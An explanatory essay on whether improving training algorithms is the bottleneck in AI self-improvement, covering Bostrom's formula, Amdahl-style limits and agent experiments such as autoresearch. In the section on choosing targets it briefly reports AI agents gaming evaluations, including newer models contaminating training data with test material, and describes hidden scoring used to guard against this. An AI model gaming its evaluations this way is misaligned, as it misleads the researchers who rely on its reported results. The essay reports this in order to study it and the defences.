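# Improving training algorithms in automated AI research, and how fast optimisation power would have to grow

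## The self-improvement loop and the claim to be judged

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. Part of the work is improving training algorithms, the procedures that turn computation and data into a working AI model. Two claims about this part matter for how fast AI could advance. The first is that improving training algorithms is a bottleneck, a slow step that limits the pace of the whole process however fast the other steps run. The second is that overcoming this bottleneck would take double-exponential growth in optimisation power, the human and AI research effort devoted to improvement per unit of time. If the process could not supply such extremely steep growth, self-improvement would slow down soon after it began.

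### Training a model

A model is a trained neural network, which is a fixed arrangement of simple calculations with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the network's output is noise. To train a language model, a program feeds the network a stretch of text and has it predict the next word. A formula called the loss scores the prediction, with lower scores for better predictions. The program then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the loss, and adjusts all the weights accordingly at once. It repeats this over trillions of words.

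That phase is pre-training. In post-training, which follows, developers give the model tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or writing programs, and use a method called reinforcement learning to adjust the weights so that whatever led to success becomes more likely. Developers increasingly look to post-training for their gains, as heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* noted when reporting on an international scientific assessment.

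A training algorithm is the set of choices that define how a network is trained: the rule that turns errors into adjustments to the network (the optimiser), the quantity to minimise (the objective), how the size of the adjustments changes over the run (the schedule), the mixture of data, and the reinforcement-learning method. Many measurements also count the architecture, which is the structure of the network itself. For example, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) counts as an algorithmic change the switch from the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

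One algorithm can produce many models. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, the research organisation Forethought points out that the learning algorithm that mastered chess in AlphaZero could also master Go. A better algorithm can therefore improve every later training run, which is one reason to treat work on the algorithm as a different task from work on any single model.

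### Measuring a better algorithm

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation an algorithm needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose an old algorithm needs 100 units of computation to train a model that scores 70% on some test, and a new one needs 25. The requirement has halved twice, so efficiency has doubled twice and is now four times its old value. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer using the old algorithm would have to increase computation to match the new one, which here is also 4.

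*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a real example by comparing OpenAI's GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 came out about a month later and performed about as well, with about a fifth of the training compute. The saving reflects everything that differed between the two companies' methods, so it can't be credited to any one idea. For the general trend, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises about threefold a year.

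These numbers are less reliable than they look, because a gain can depend on the scale at which it is measured. In experiments on small networks, Gundlach and colleagues found that a transformer beat an LSTM by a factor of 7.9 at a lenient loss target and by a factor of 29 at a stricter one. Gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate effects of the improvements they tested predicted a combined gain of 21.7 over the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9. Both findings matter when counting doublings of efficiency, and the second means that improvements found one at a time may together yield less than the product of their separate gains.

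### From Good's argument to a working loop

The mathematician I. J. Good published the classic form of the self-improvement argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People often leave out this condition when they quote the passage.

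Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, which roughly describes what developers later built. He said much less about how much improvement a given increase in effort would produce. He thought it fairly probable that, if a machine of ordinary human ability were possible at all, doubling the cost would produce an ultraintelligent one, but this was a very optimistic guess. His argument implies that machines would improve but doesn't establish how fast.

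With present methods, the loop starts when an AI system proposes a change to the training algorithm, writes the code and runs experiments to see whether the change helps. If it does, developers use the new algorithm to train the next model. That model is either a better researcher or an equally good one that needs less compute, so more copies can run on the same chips. Either way, more research effort is available for the next change. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes this as a chain in which AI₁ creates AI₂, which creates AI₃, and uses "generation time" for the time one trip round the loop takes.

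AI could also improve itself by designing better chips or building more of them, but training algorithms get special attention because the delays are shorter. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the main delay in the software loop at about three months, which is the time it takes to train a new leading model. It estimates that bringing new chip technology into production takes many months and building a factory takes years. A better training algorithm needs no new equipment and can be used in the next training run.

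Parts of the loop already exist. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. In nearly all of them, an automatic signal, such as a test suite or a proof checker, identifies improvements while people audit the results. The survey also cites the AI company Anthropic, which reported that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, though people still chose which research problems to pursue. A survey of papers will understate what the leading companies do because it covers only what they publish.

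### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put a rate on the process in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, gives his formula in words:

*Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. If a laboratory applies 100 units of effort a month to a system with a recalcitrance of 50, the system improves by 2 units a month. If recalcitrance then rises to 100, the laboratory needs 200 units of effort a month to keep the same pace.

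Bostrom expected optimisation power to climb once AI reached human level, at first because success would attract money and researchers. After a later "crossover", the system would drive most of its own improvement, so optimisation power would grow with its ability. He was less definite about recalcitrance, which he found hard to judge for AI algorithms but thought might be very low if the field lacked only one last insight. The reading-group guide, whose author did not find the overall argument convincing, lists the steps it seems to need. One is that recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence, which the claim about double-exponential growth in effect denies.

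The predicted growth depends heavily on how recalcitrance behaves. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) let recalcitrance rise in proportion to intelligence as well, and growth became linear. He expected this rise because a system would make the easy discoveries first and then have to search longer for each of the rest. Benthall did not consider this decisive, and it isn't, because the formula doesn't determine how recalcitrance behaves.

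The formula also lacks units. Bostrom described his equations as "intended for illustration only", as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pointed out in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. Recent models avoid this problem by replacing intelligence with algorithmic efficiency, since computation can be counted. But Ord observes that such a model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of AI labour, and leaves open whether the systems become more intelligent.

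### Exponential and double-exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period. It grows double-exponentially when the exponent itself grows exponentially. Starting both from 2:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Double-exponential | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 4,294,967,296 |

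Each entry in the exponential row is double the previous one, while each entry in the double-exponential row is the previous one squared. All the entries are powers of two, with exponents 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 in the exponential row and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 in the double-exponential row. If the unit were one full-time researcher, the exponential project would employ 64 people in the sixth period, and the double-exponential project about half the world's population. The rows are identical for the first two periods, so it would be hard to distinguish them using a short record of data.

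Some models of self-improvement produce growth that is steeper than a double exponential and reaches infinity at a finite date, which a double exponential never does. Ord treats the two as different kinds of explosion and argues that discussions have often conflated them.

### The claim as a chain of premises

The double-exponential claim seems to have no standard statement in the literature. In its strongest form it runs:

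1. The training algorithm must itself be optimised. More computation and data under a fixed algorithm will not keep the loop going.
2. Each gain is harder than the last. Every further doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes a constant multiple of the effort that the previous doubling took.
3. The loop needs ever larger gains. To keep accelerating, it must produce more doublings in each period than in the period before, and the number per period must itself grow by a constant factor.
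4. Therefore the optimisation power required grows double-exponentially.

Rising difficulty alone makes effort grow exponentially, not double exponentially as the conclusion requires. If each doubling takes twice the effort of the last and the loop needs one doubling per period, the effort per period goes 1, 2, 4, 8. Effort grows double exponentially only when the number of doublings per period also grows by a constant factor each period, because effort is exponential in the total number of doublings.

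The closest published position is the "intelligence fizzle", which Yudkowsky (2013) describes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as one of several stances in the debate, though not his own. On this view, most interesting tasks in computer science need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in performance, because the space of possible solutions is exponentially large and the easy ones run out quickly. An AI that reinvests its gains would therefore see diminishing returns, and its improvement would soon level off. In the fizzle, effort grows exponentially with performance. If performance must also grow exponentially over time, effort has to grow double-exponentially.

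Economists call their version of the rising-difficulty premise the fishing-out effect: the more ideas people have already found, the harder the next one is to find. Yudkowsky describes a counterargument from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in cognitive ability did not require exponentially more evolutionary effort. He calls his summary "incredibly oversimplified", and evolution is an odd guide to how hard it is to improve an optimiser. Still, the argument shows that the rising-difficulty premise needs evidence.

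The demand for ever larger gains comes instead from what people mean by an explosion, which is progress that keeps speeding up. Someone who would count steady exponential progress as success doesn't need this premise, and without it the double exponential no longer follows. "Ever larger gains" also has no definite meaning until someone specifies a scale, such as the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Ord gives the example of chess, where the usual Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. Chess programs whose ratings rise by the same number of points each year are improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

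Related work divides the problem in a similar way. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* takes up the returns to software research, the computing power that discovery may require and the time it takes to train new systems as separate matters. Someone judging the two claims has to answer these questions, in this order:

1. Is improving the training algorithm a separate task from improving a model, and does the loop depend on it?
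2. How much of that task can AI systems do now?
3. If each gain takes more effort than the last, how fast must optimisation power grow, and under what conditions is the growth double-exponential?
4. How much optimisation power does the loop itself supply as its algorithms improve, and does the supply keep up with the requirement?
5. What do the historical data show about how much efficiency a given amount of research effort buys?
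6. How far do the computation needed for experiments and the time needed for training runs hold the loop back, even when research effort is plentiful?

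## Telling work on the training algorithm apart from work on the model

A company that announces a better AI model may have used more computation, gathered better data or found a better training algorithm. The difference matters because the company can reuse the algorithm for its next model but will have to pay for the extra computation again.

### Two nested problems

Training a model is a search for good weights. Improving the training algorithm is a search for a better way to carry out that search, so one problem sits inside the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes them as an inner and an outer loop. In simplified form, with θ for the weights, ω for the algorithm and L for the loss:

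*Inner loop:* θ(ω) = the weights θ that minimise L on the training data, using algorithm ω

*Outer loop:* best ω = the algorithm ω for which θ(ω) has the lowest L on test data

The inner loop keeps the training algorithm fixed. The outer loop compares algorithms by scoring the models they produce on data not used in training, since an algorithm that only helped a network memorise its training text would be useless. It compares them across a set of tasks because an algorithm that suits one task may fail on another. In the original formula, ω stands for numerical settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, but the same structure applies to bigger choices, such as the optimiser or the mixture of data.

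Training stops when the budget runs out, before the inner problem is completely solved, so researchers compare algorithms by how good a model each one produces with a given amount of computation. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own experience, counts a training procedure as improved only if it produces a better model than the old procedure from the same starting point, with the same resources and under the same test.

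Suppose a training procedure takes a fresh network to 70% on some test with 100 hours of computation, and another 100 hours takes the same network to 74%. The extra training improved the model but not the procedure, which would still take another fresh network to 70% in 100 hours. Now suppose a revised procedure takes a fresh network to 73% in 100 hours. The resulting model is slightly worse than the 74% one, but the revised procedure, unlike the extra training, will help with later models.

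### How the two kinds of work differ

| | Work on the model | Work on the training algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights | The optimiser, objective, schedule, data recipe or reinforcement-learning method |
| Feedback | A correction for every weight | A score for the whole run |
| Cost of one trial | One small step of training | A training run, usually of a small model |
| What the next generation inherits | Often nothing directly | The improved algorithm |

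The biggest difference between the two kinds of work is probably the feedback they get. Each training step in a network with a billion weights gives a correction for every weight, while a trial of a new algorithm gives only a handful of numbers at the end of a run. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that, for robots, evaluators can score an improvement procedure only indirectly, through the systems it produces. If a researcher changes several things in the procedure and the final score rises, they need more runs to find out which change was responsible.

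Those runs take a lot of compute. Yang (2026), in a Stanford dissertation defence, described experiments that tested each idea for better pre-training by training a small language model on eight high-end chips until its loss fell to a set value. With the baseline code this took 36.9 minutes, which is little compute by the standards of the field because the model is tiny compared with a commercial one. The drawback of such small trials is that the size of a gain can depend on the scale at which researchers measure it, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer.

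Small gains are also hard to detect. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, reports a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1% improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games. If the new version won 5,050 of 10,000 games and lost the rest, it would be 50 wins above an even score, and luck alone would typically produce a gap of about that size. A home computer can play 10,000 games in about a day, but confirming an equally small improvement in a training algorithm could take many training runs.

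The last row of the table needs qualification. When developers change a network's size or architecture, the old weights generally no longer fit, so they usually start again from random ones and keep the code and the recipe. But companies disclose little about how often they start from scratch. Luo and colleagues note that robotics researchers rarely retrain large pretrained controllers from scratch and mostly continue training the ones they have. An old model can also help teach a new one by writing some of its training data. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares the inheritance of learned improvements to Lamarckian evolution, in which organisms pass on characteristics they acquired during their lives. So what a model has learned can be kept, but only if someone deliberately passes it on.

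### Why training a model does not improve the training

Developers train nearly all current models by gradient descent, which makes repeated small adjustments to the weights. In the notation above, it changes θ but not ω. Running it for longer improves the model without changing the training method.

A training algorithm can behave differently as training goes on without being changed itself. Many optimisers, for example, keep running averages of past corrections and use them to set the size of later adjustments. The rule for computing and using the averages stays the same, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) classes this as merely executing an unchanged procedure. The same distinction applies to reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to grip objects under a fixed penalty for letting them slip. More practice improves the grip,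 whereas a search that revised the penalty would change the training procedure.

People have always changed the training procedure by hand. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) describe how automated learning has gradually come to change more of it. During the era of scaling that began in the 2010s, automated learning found the weights, while the architecture, data, objective and update rule were mostly fixed. Models then began to write some of their own training data and judge their own answers, and both techniques are now standard at the leading companies. In December 2025, Weston and Foerster still described AI that improves its own architecture and code as in its infancy, but several systems that work directly on training algorithms have appeared in 2026.

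Whether the self-improvement loop depends on this last step is a separate question. The double-exponential argument assumes that more computation and data under a fixed algorithm won't keep the loop going, and there is some evidence for that assumption. Luo and colleagues cite work in which robots that gathered extra data on their own often made modest gains that levelled off and sometimes reversed. In one of Yang's experiments, a language model trained repeatedly on the same text stopped improving, while one with an unlimited supply of fresh text did better. But the first model lacked fresh text. A developer with growing supplies of both data and computation could get better models from a fixed algorithm for a long time, and scaling in the 2010s produced large gains in roughly this way. The assumption is much more plausible if the loop has to run on a fixed stock of chips, because a better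 algorithm is then the main way to get more from each training run.

### Object level and meta level

Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction in essays that predate the deep-learning boom. He calls the thing being improved the object level and the process that improves it the meta level. In biology, cats and butterflies are on the object level, and natural selection is on the meta level. A cat's brain learns throughout its life, but that learning is lost when the cat dies, so it doesn't accumulate over generations. Genetic changes do accumulate, but they almost never alter how natural selection works. Yudkowsky treats sexual reproduction as one of the rare exceptions.

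Human science fits the same pattern in Yudkowsky's account. Each discovery helps with the next, and some inventions, such as the scientific method, even improve how people look for discoveries. But the brain that does the work has stayed much the same. He calls such an unchanging optimiser a protected level, and thinks that an AI able to rewrite its own optimising process would have none. He therefore regards past growth, in biology or the economy, as a poor guide to what such an AI would do. He compares the difference to that between collecting a constant return on an investment each year and reinvesting the return so that it compounds.

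The distinction carries over well to deep learning, with the weights in place of the cat's brain. A training algorithm is a protected level during a run, since nothing the model learns can change it. But researchers have always felt free to change it between runs. Only the models' contribution to those changes is new, so the break with the past may be less sharp than Yudkowsky's picture suggests. He also identifies a feedback path without showing how strong it is. An AI system might have full access to its own training code and find little worth changing.

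### Is there any source code to rewrite?

In Yudkowsky's early writing, the self-improving system was a "seed AI", a program that could read and rewrite its own source code. In one of his examples, an AI is asked to design a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. Since the AI uses such an algorithm itself, it can install the new one and become better at the next task.

Critics have argued that this doesn't carry over to deep learning. A modern model comes out of an automated search over weights and has no tidy modules that a human or AI programmer could read and repair. Checking that an edit to the weights had done no damage elsewhere might be as complicated as the weights themselves. The realistic alternative is to train a successor, which for a leading model costs many millions of dollars each time. On this view, AI systems will help to develop better AI systems, but this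 will look like ordinary, expensive engineering and won't suddenly accelerate.

The reply is that a deep-learning system does have source code, but the critics mistakenly looked for it in the weights. This code consists of the programs that define the architecture, collect the data, run the training and put the finished network to use. Its core may be only a few thousand lines long. The weights are more like compiled code, the machine-readable output that a compiler generates from a program. Programmers usually change the source and compile again rather than edit compiled code by hand. An AI system could likewise change the training code and retrain the network without understanding any of the weights.

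This reply seems right that the training algorithm can be rewritten even though the weights are opaque. But its comparison with a compiler leaves out how much slower and less predictable training is. Compiling a program usually takes seconds or minutes, and a programmer can largely predict from the source what the program will do. Training a leading model takes months, and nobody can predict its abilities from the training code, because most of its knowledge comes from the data. The reply therefore doesn't answer the critics' point that the cycles are slow and expensive.

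A second disagreement is about how much AI could gain from better training code. Some critics accept that the training code is the source code but doubt that improving it would help much, because they expect the steeply diminishing returns of the "intelligence fizzle" with any algorithm. Their opponents point out that people learn with far less data and energy than AI models do, so a much more efficient method must be possible, though it may not resemble today's.

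History gives more direct evidence. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5 times a year on average, which is hard to call small. It doesn't fully answer the critics, because returns may still diminish just as quickly from the new starting point. In at least one case, though, a new design also changed how quickly returns diminish. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the target became stricter, which would not have happened if the saving had been the same at every scale.

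### Cases that blur the line

Much of what people call self-improvement falls somewhere between changing the weights and changing the algorithm. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts such cases by function. Anything that governs how the system does its tasks belongs with the model, and anything that governs how it learns belongs with the learning choices, which correspond roughly to the training algorithm. An instruction that tells a coding agent to run tests before submitting its work therefore belongs with the model, while an instruction for picking which corrected solutions go into the next training set belongs with the learning choices. Both are short pieces of text, so the form of a change is a poor guide to where it belongs.

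Pu and colleagues add a third level for the mechanism that revises the learning choices. In their example, an agent first adjusts its rule for selecting training examples based on how often it has failed, then replaces this method of adjustment with a search over several candidate rules. This changes how the agent improves its own training, and Pu and colleagues reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that do this.

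*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. It changes the weights by a recipe that somebody chose beforehand, so it is generally work on the model. But good starting weights make later learning faster, so it isn't obvious whether they count as part of the model or part of the training algorithm. The two surveys disagree. Pu and colleagues include starting weights among the learning choices. Luo and colleagues treat them as something a later learner can benefit from, and say that the procedure has improved only when the way of learning has changed. Either convention works if people apply it consistently, but without one, a developer could mistake the benefit of a good starting model for a better algorithm.

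*Self-generated data* is a harder case, because the data recipe is part of the training algorithm. Yang describes an AI system as the output of a learning algorithm applied to a training signal, and separates the ability to generate the signal from the ability to design the algorithm. In one of his experiments, researchers trained a language model from scratch, then fine-tuned it to generate new documents related to existing ones. They trained a second model on a mixture of the real and synthetic text. With the same training computation, the second model performed better than one trained repeatedly on the real text alone, and achieved about 40% of the improvement that came from unlimited real text. The first model supplied better data but didn't improve the algorithm, because people devised the recipe for producing and using the documents.

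*Scaffolds* are the software around a model, such as its prompts, tools and memory. A better scaffold can make the same weights much more useful. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) describes STOP, a system that applies a program-improving program to its own code while the underlying language model stays the same. This is a kind of self-improvement, but it doesn't change how the model is trained. Scaffolds matter more for the training algorithm when the model's task is AI research. *RSI-Opt* (2026) describes one agent that improves how another agent designs optimisers, while the language model's weights stay fixed. A self-improvement loop can therefore change the training algorithm without changing the weights of the model doing the research.

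Some part of these systems still usually stays fixed. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an outer agent repeatedly rewrites the code of an inner one, but the rule for choosing between the rewrites never changes. A system can also change its method of improvement without making it better. *RSI-Opt* acknowledges that a further comparison, with equal budgets, would be needed to tell whether building on earlier versions had helped more than making the same number of independent attempts. Luo and colleagues likewise found no study of physical robots that had isolated a gain due to recursion.

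*Learned optimisers* are the main exception to the rule that gradient descent does not change the training algorithm. In a learned optimiser, a trained network replaces the hand-written formula that adjusts the weights. Researchers can train this network by gradient descent too, adjusting its parameters according to how well other networks learn when it trains them. Gradient descent then improves a training algorithm because people have applied it to that task, but the procedure for training the optimiser remains fixed.

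*A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* goes further and merges the levels by using a network whose weights determine how those same weights change. The network performed competitively when learning from a few examples and in simple game environments. The paper notes that designs of this type date from the 1990s but that researchers had rarely tested them in practice. The line between model and algorithm can therefore disappear in principle, though it is still fairly clear for today's large language models.

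### How a neglected part becomes a bottleneck

A training algorithm has many parts, and AI systems will probably be better at improving some than others. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model to show why this matters. Suppose training involves two necessary processes, each with its own algorithm. Call their efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and the overall efficiency A. If the computation costs of the two processes add up, then:

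*1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂*

Efficiency is the inverse of cost, so the formula just says that the total cost is the sum of the two separate costs. Let both efficiencies start at 1, which makes the total cost 2 and the overall efficiency 0.5. Now suppose that AI systems improve only the second process:

| A₂ | Total cost (1/A) | Overall efficiency (A) | Gain over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
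| 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 times |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 1.82 times |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.98 times |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 2 times |

A tenfold gain in A₂ raises overall efficiency by a factor of only 1.82. A second tenfold gain adds about 9% to that. Even if the second process required no resources, overall efficiency could at most double, because the first process would still require as many as it did at the start.

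The limit of two assumes that each process initially accounts for half the cost. If the neglected process had started with a tenth of the cost, the limit would have been ten. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a program can run when only part of it is sped up.

Progress on the second process can speed itself up for a while. A higher A₂ raises overall efficiency, which makes the AI systems more capable, and they then improve A₂ faster. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". It weakens as the second process gets further ahead of the first. A 1% improvement in A₂ raises overall efficiency by 0.5% at the start but by only 0.09% once A₂ has reached 10, so the AI systems gain much less capability from each improvement. The spurt stalls unless they also begin to speed up progress on the first process.

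It can also end because the part that AI is improving has little room left to improve. A kernel is a low-level program that carries out a network's calculations on a chip. If kernels already run at 50% efficiency, even perfect ones would be only twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still have much more room to improve.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little time and compute, as in making finished models run more efficiently, and less where it takes more, as in finding better architectures. They reason from first principles and ask for data on which algorithms benefit most. Their expectation fits the difference in feedback between the two levels, since a programmer can time a new kernel in minutes, while testing a new architecture requires training runs, preferably at more than one scale. If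 they are right, the bottleneck is narrower than the claim about training algorithms suggests, and lies in the parts of the algorithm that are slow to test.

Their formula assumes that the total resources training uses are the sum of what each part uses, but some improvements multiply together instead. If a better optimiser halves the number of training steps and a better kernel halves the time each step takes, training takes a quarter of the time. Progress on the kernel is then just as valuable whether or not the optimiser improves, and neglecting the optimiser slows overall progress but doesn't cap it. Real training probably involves both kinds of combination. The additive kind may be one reason, besides overlap, why the combined gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured fell so far short of the product of the separate gains.

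A growth spurt and a lasting acceleration would look alike at first. Where the total computation needed is the sum of what each process needs, developers could tell them apart by tracking the share that goes to processes AI has not improved. In the example above, that share rises from 50% to 91% as A₂ increases from 1 to 10.

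## Using AI to search for a better training algorithm

Researchers automated parts of this search long before language models could write useful code. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the work from programs that tried different numerical settings to programs that searched for the learning rule. AutoML-Zero evolved learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, and another search program discovered the optimiser Lion. But people had to specify in advance what each program could try. An AI agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, has far more freedom because it can read a whole training program and rewrite any part of it.

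The best-known example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released in March 2026. It gives an agent one file of training code for a small language model. The agent edits the file, trains the model for five minutes on one chip, and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better than before. In one two-day session, according to Fortune (2026), an agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, it trained about 11% faster.

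A complete search for a better training algorithm has eight steps:

1. Choose a target and a budget.
2. Propose a change.
3. Test the change in a small training run.
4. Tune the old algorithm as carefully as the new one.
5. Repeat the comparison with other random seeds.
6. Test the change at a larger scale.
7. Combine it with earlier gains.
8. Adopt it for the main training run.

Autoresearch automates the proposals and the small tests, and leaves most of the other steps to people.

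### Choosing a target, proposing changes and running small tests

A researcher can fix the training time and measure how good the model becomes, as autoresearch does, or fix the quality and measure the time. The GPT-2 speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible, does the second. Both targets reward faster code as well as better learning. If a new kernel doubles the speed of training, the model trains on twice as much text in five minutes and ends up better, although it learns no more from each word. To separate the two effects, the researcher also has to compare models trained on the same amount of text.

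A short budget also favours changes that help early in training, whether or not the benefit lasts. This problem shows up when longer runs of the old and new code end with the same performance.

An agent may also raise its score without improving anything, most blatantly by training the model on the test questions, which the model then answers much better than fresh ones. This happens in practice. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* because newer Claude models either gave erratic results or contaminated the training data, for example with test material. Chi and colleagues guard against such tricks by hiding the final evaluation. Their agents can check a rough score as often as they like, but a separate program retrains the model from the submitted code and scores it where the agent has no access. The protection is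 incomplete because in some tasks both scores draw on the same data.

An agent can propose changes that are too small, which is easy to spot because the log fills with nearly identical trials. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) let one agent adjust only 14 numerical settings of the autoresearch model. It made tiny changes close to its starting values and finished with a worse model than random guessing produced.

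Small test runs also fail for mundane reasons. Many proposed settings need more memory than the chip has, so the run crashes. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, one method that used a language model to choose settings crashed in 48% of its trials, even though it could see the full record of earlier crashes. Random guessing crashed in 56%. Crashes are easy to notice, but a bug that makes a good idea look slightly bad may never be found. In Chi and colleagues' tests, one agent that was removing unneeded weights from a model got an error score of 572, where the original method scored 53.4. The gap was so large that the agent looked for the cause and found that its code was overwriting data it still needed. It might well have dropped the idea if the score had been 55.

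### Giving the old algorithm a fair chance

If an agent spends two days improving some training code and the new code beats the old, part of the gain may come from tuning that the old code never had. A fair comparison requires tuning the old algorithm with the same effort.

Ferreira and colleagues did this for autoresearch. They compared nine ways of improving a model with about 50 million weights, and gave each method 24 hours of five-minute training runs on one chip, three times over. Four of the methods were classical tuning programs, which contain no language model. Such a program keeps a statistical record of which settings have worked and tries more like them. Some of the results, as the average of the best score in each of the three attempts, were:

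| Method | Score (lower is better) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | about 0.991 | – |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Agent editing the code, with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| Agent editing the code, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| Best classical method (TPE) | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Hybrid of classical method and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

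The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agent with Opus 4.6 still falls short of the best classical method. The difference is 0.0002 bits per byte, roughly a tenth of the variation between repeats, so it seems fairer to call it a tie. Even a tie weakens the case that the agent invented a better algorithm, because ordinary tuning of 14 numbers achieved the same gain.

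The best-performing method was a hybrid in which a classical program called CMA-ES ran the search. In 30% of trials, a language model received CMA-ES's current best estimates and could override its proposal. The hybrid worked even with a very small language model, which suggests that the agents' main weakness was keeping track of what they had tried.

The comparison leaves out the time the language models spent thinking, which favours the agents, and uses models from early 2026, which favours the classical methods. A classical method also can't add anything that isn't on its list of settings. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), an analysis of 10,000 agent experiments, reaches the opposite conclusion from Ferreira and colleagues on whether such agents do more than tune. Both may be right about their own set-ups, because the amount an agent can gain by changing the architecture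 depends on how good the starting architecture was.

Chance can also make a comparison unfair, because two searches with different random seeds can give quite different results. A random seed is a number that determines a run's random choices, such as the initial weights of a network. One of the three attempts with CMA-ES alone reached 0.9741, nearly level with the best hybrid, while another reached only 0.9829. A single attempt could therefore have placed CMA-ES near the top of the ranking or in the middle.

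The more changes an agent tries, the more will pass by luck. If it tried 700 changes that all did nothing, and the test wrongly passed a useless change 5% of the time, about 35 would pass. So an agent keeping 20 changes out of 700 is, on its own, weak evidence that those changes help. The remedy is to test the kept changes again with fresh seeds, because a gain that came from luck will shrink or disappear.

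### From a small gain to the main training run

Karpathy's 20 changes passed a different check by working on a larger model as well. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the changes, which an agent developed on a 12-layer network, also cut the time a 24-layer network took to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That would be unlikely if all 20 changes were useless. But both networks are tiny by commercial standards, and a gain can change with scale.

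Combined changes need their own test because their gains can overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. gu-log describes the 20 gains as additive. Any overlap can't have inflated the 11%, because it was measured with all 20 changes together. The average gain is a little over half a percent per change, so nobody could confirm most of the changes individually without many repeated runs.

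Karpathy then told the agent to look for ideas in the code from the GPT-2 speedrun. This second round cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Some of the gain came from new connections inside the network, which no tuning of existing settings would have found. However, the agent borrowed these ideas from code that people had already published. The agent showed that it could find an idea, fit it into another program and check that the result worked, which is a large part of what human researchers do.

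The last step is to put the change into a leading model's training run. According to OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (September 2026), researchers have to design the improvement, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the successful ideas into the core run. OpenAI notes that a failure at any of these points can hold up everything else. Mistakes also do the most damage at this step, because a flaw that small tests missed may waste months of training on thousands of chips.

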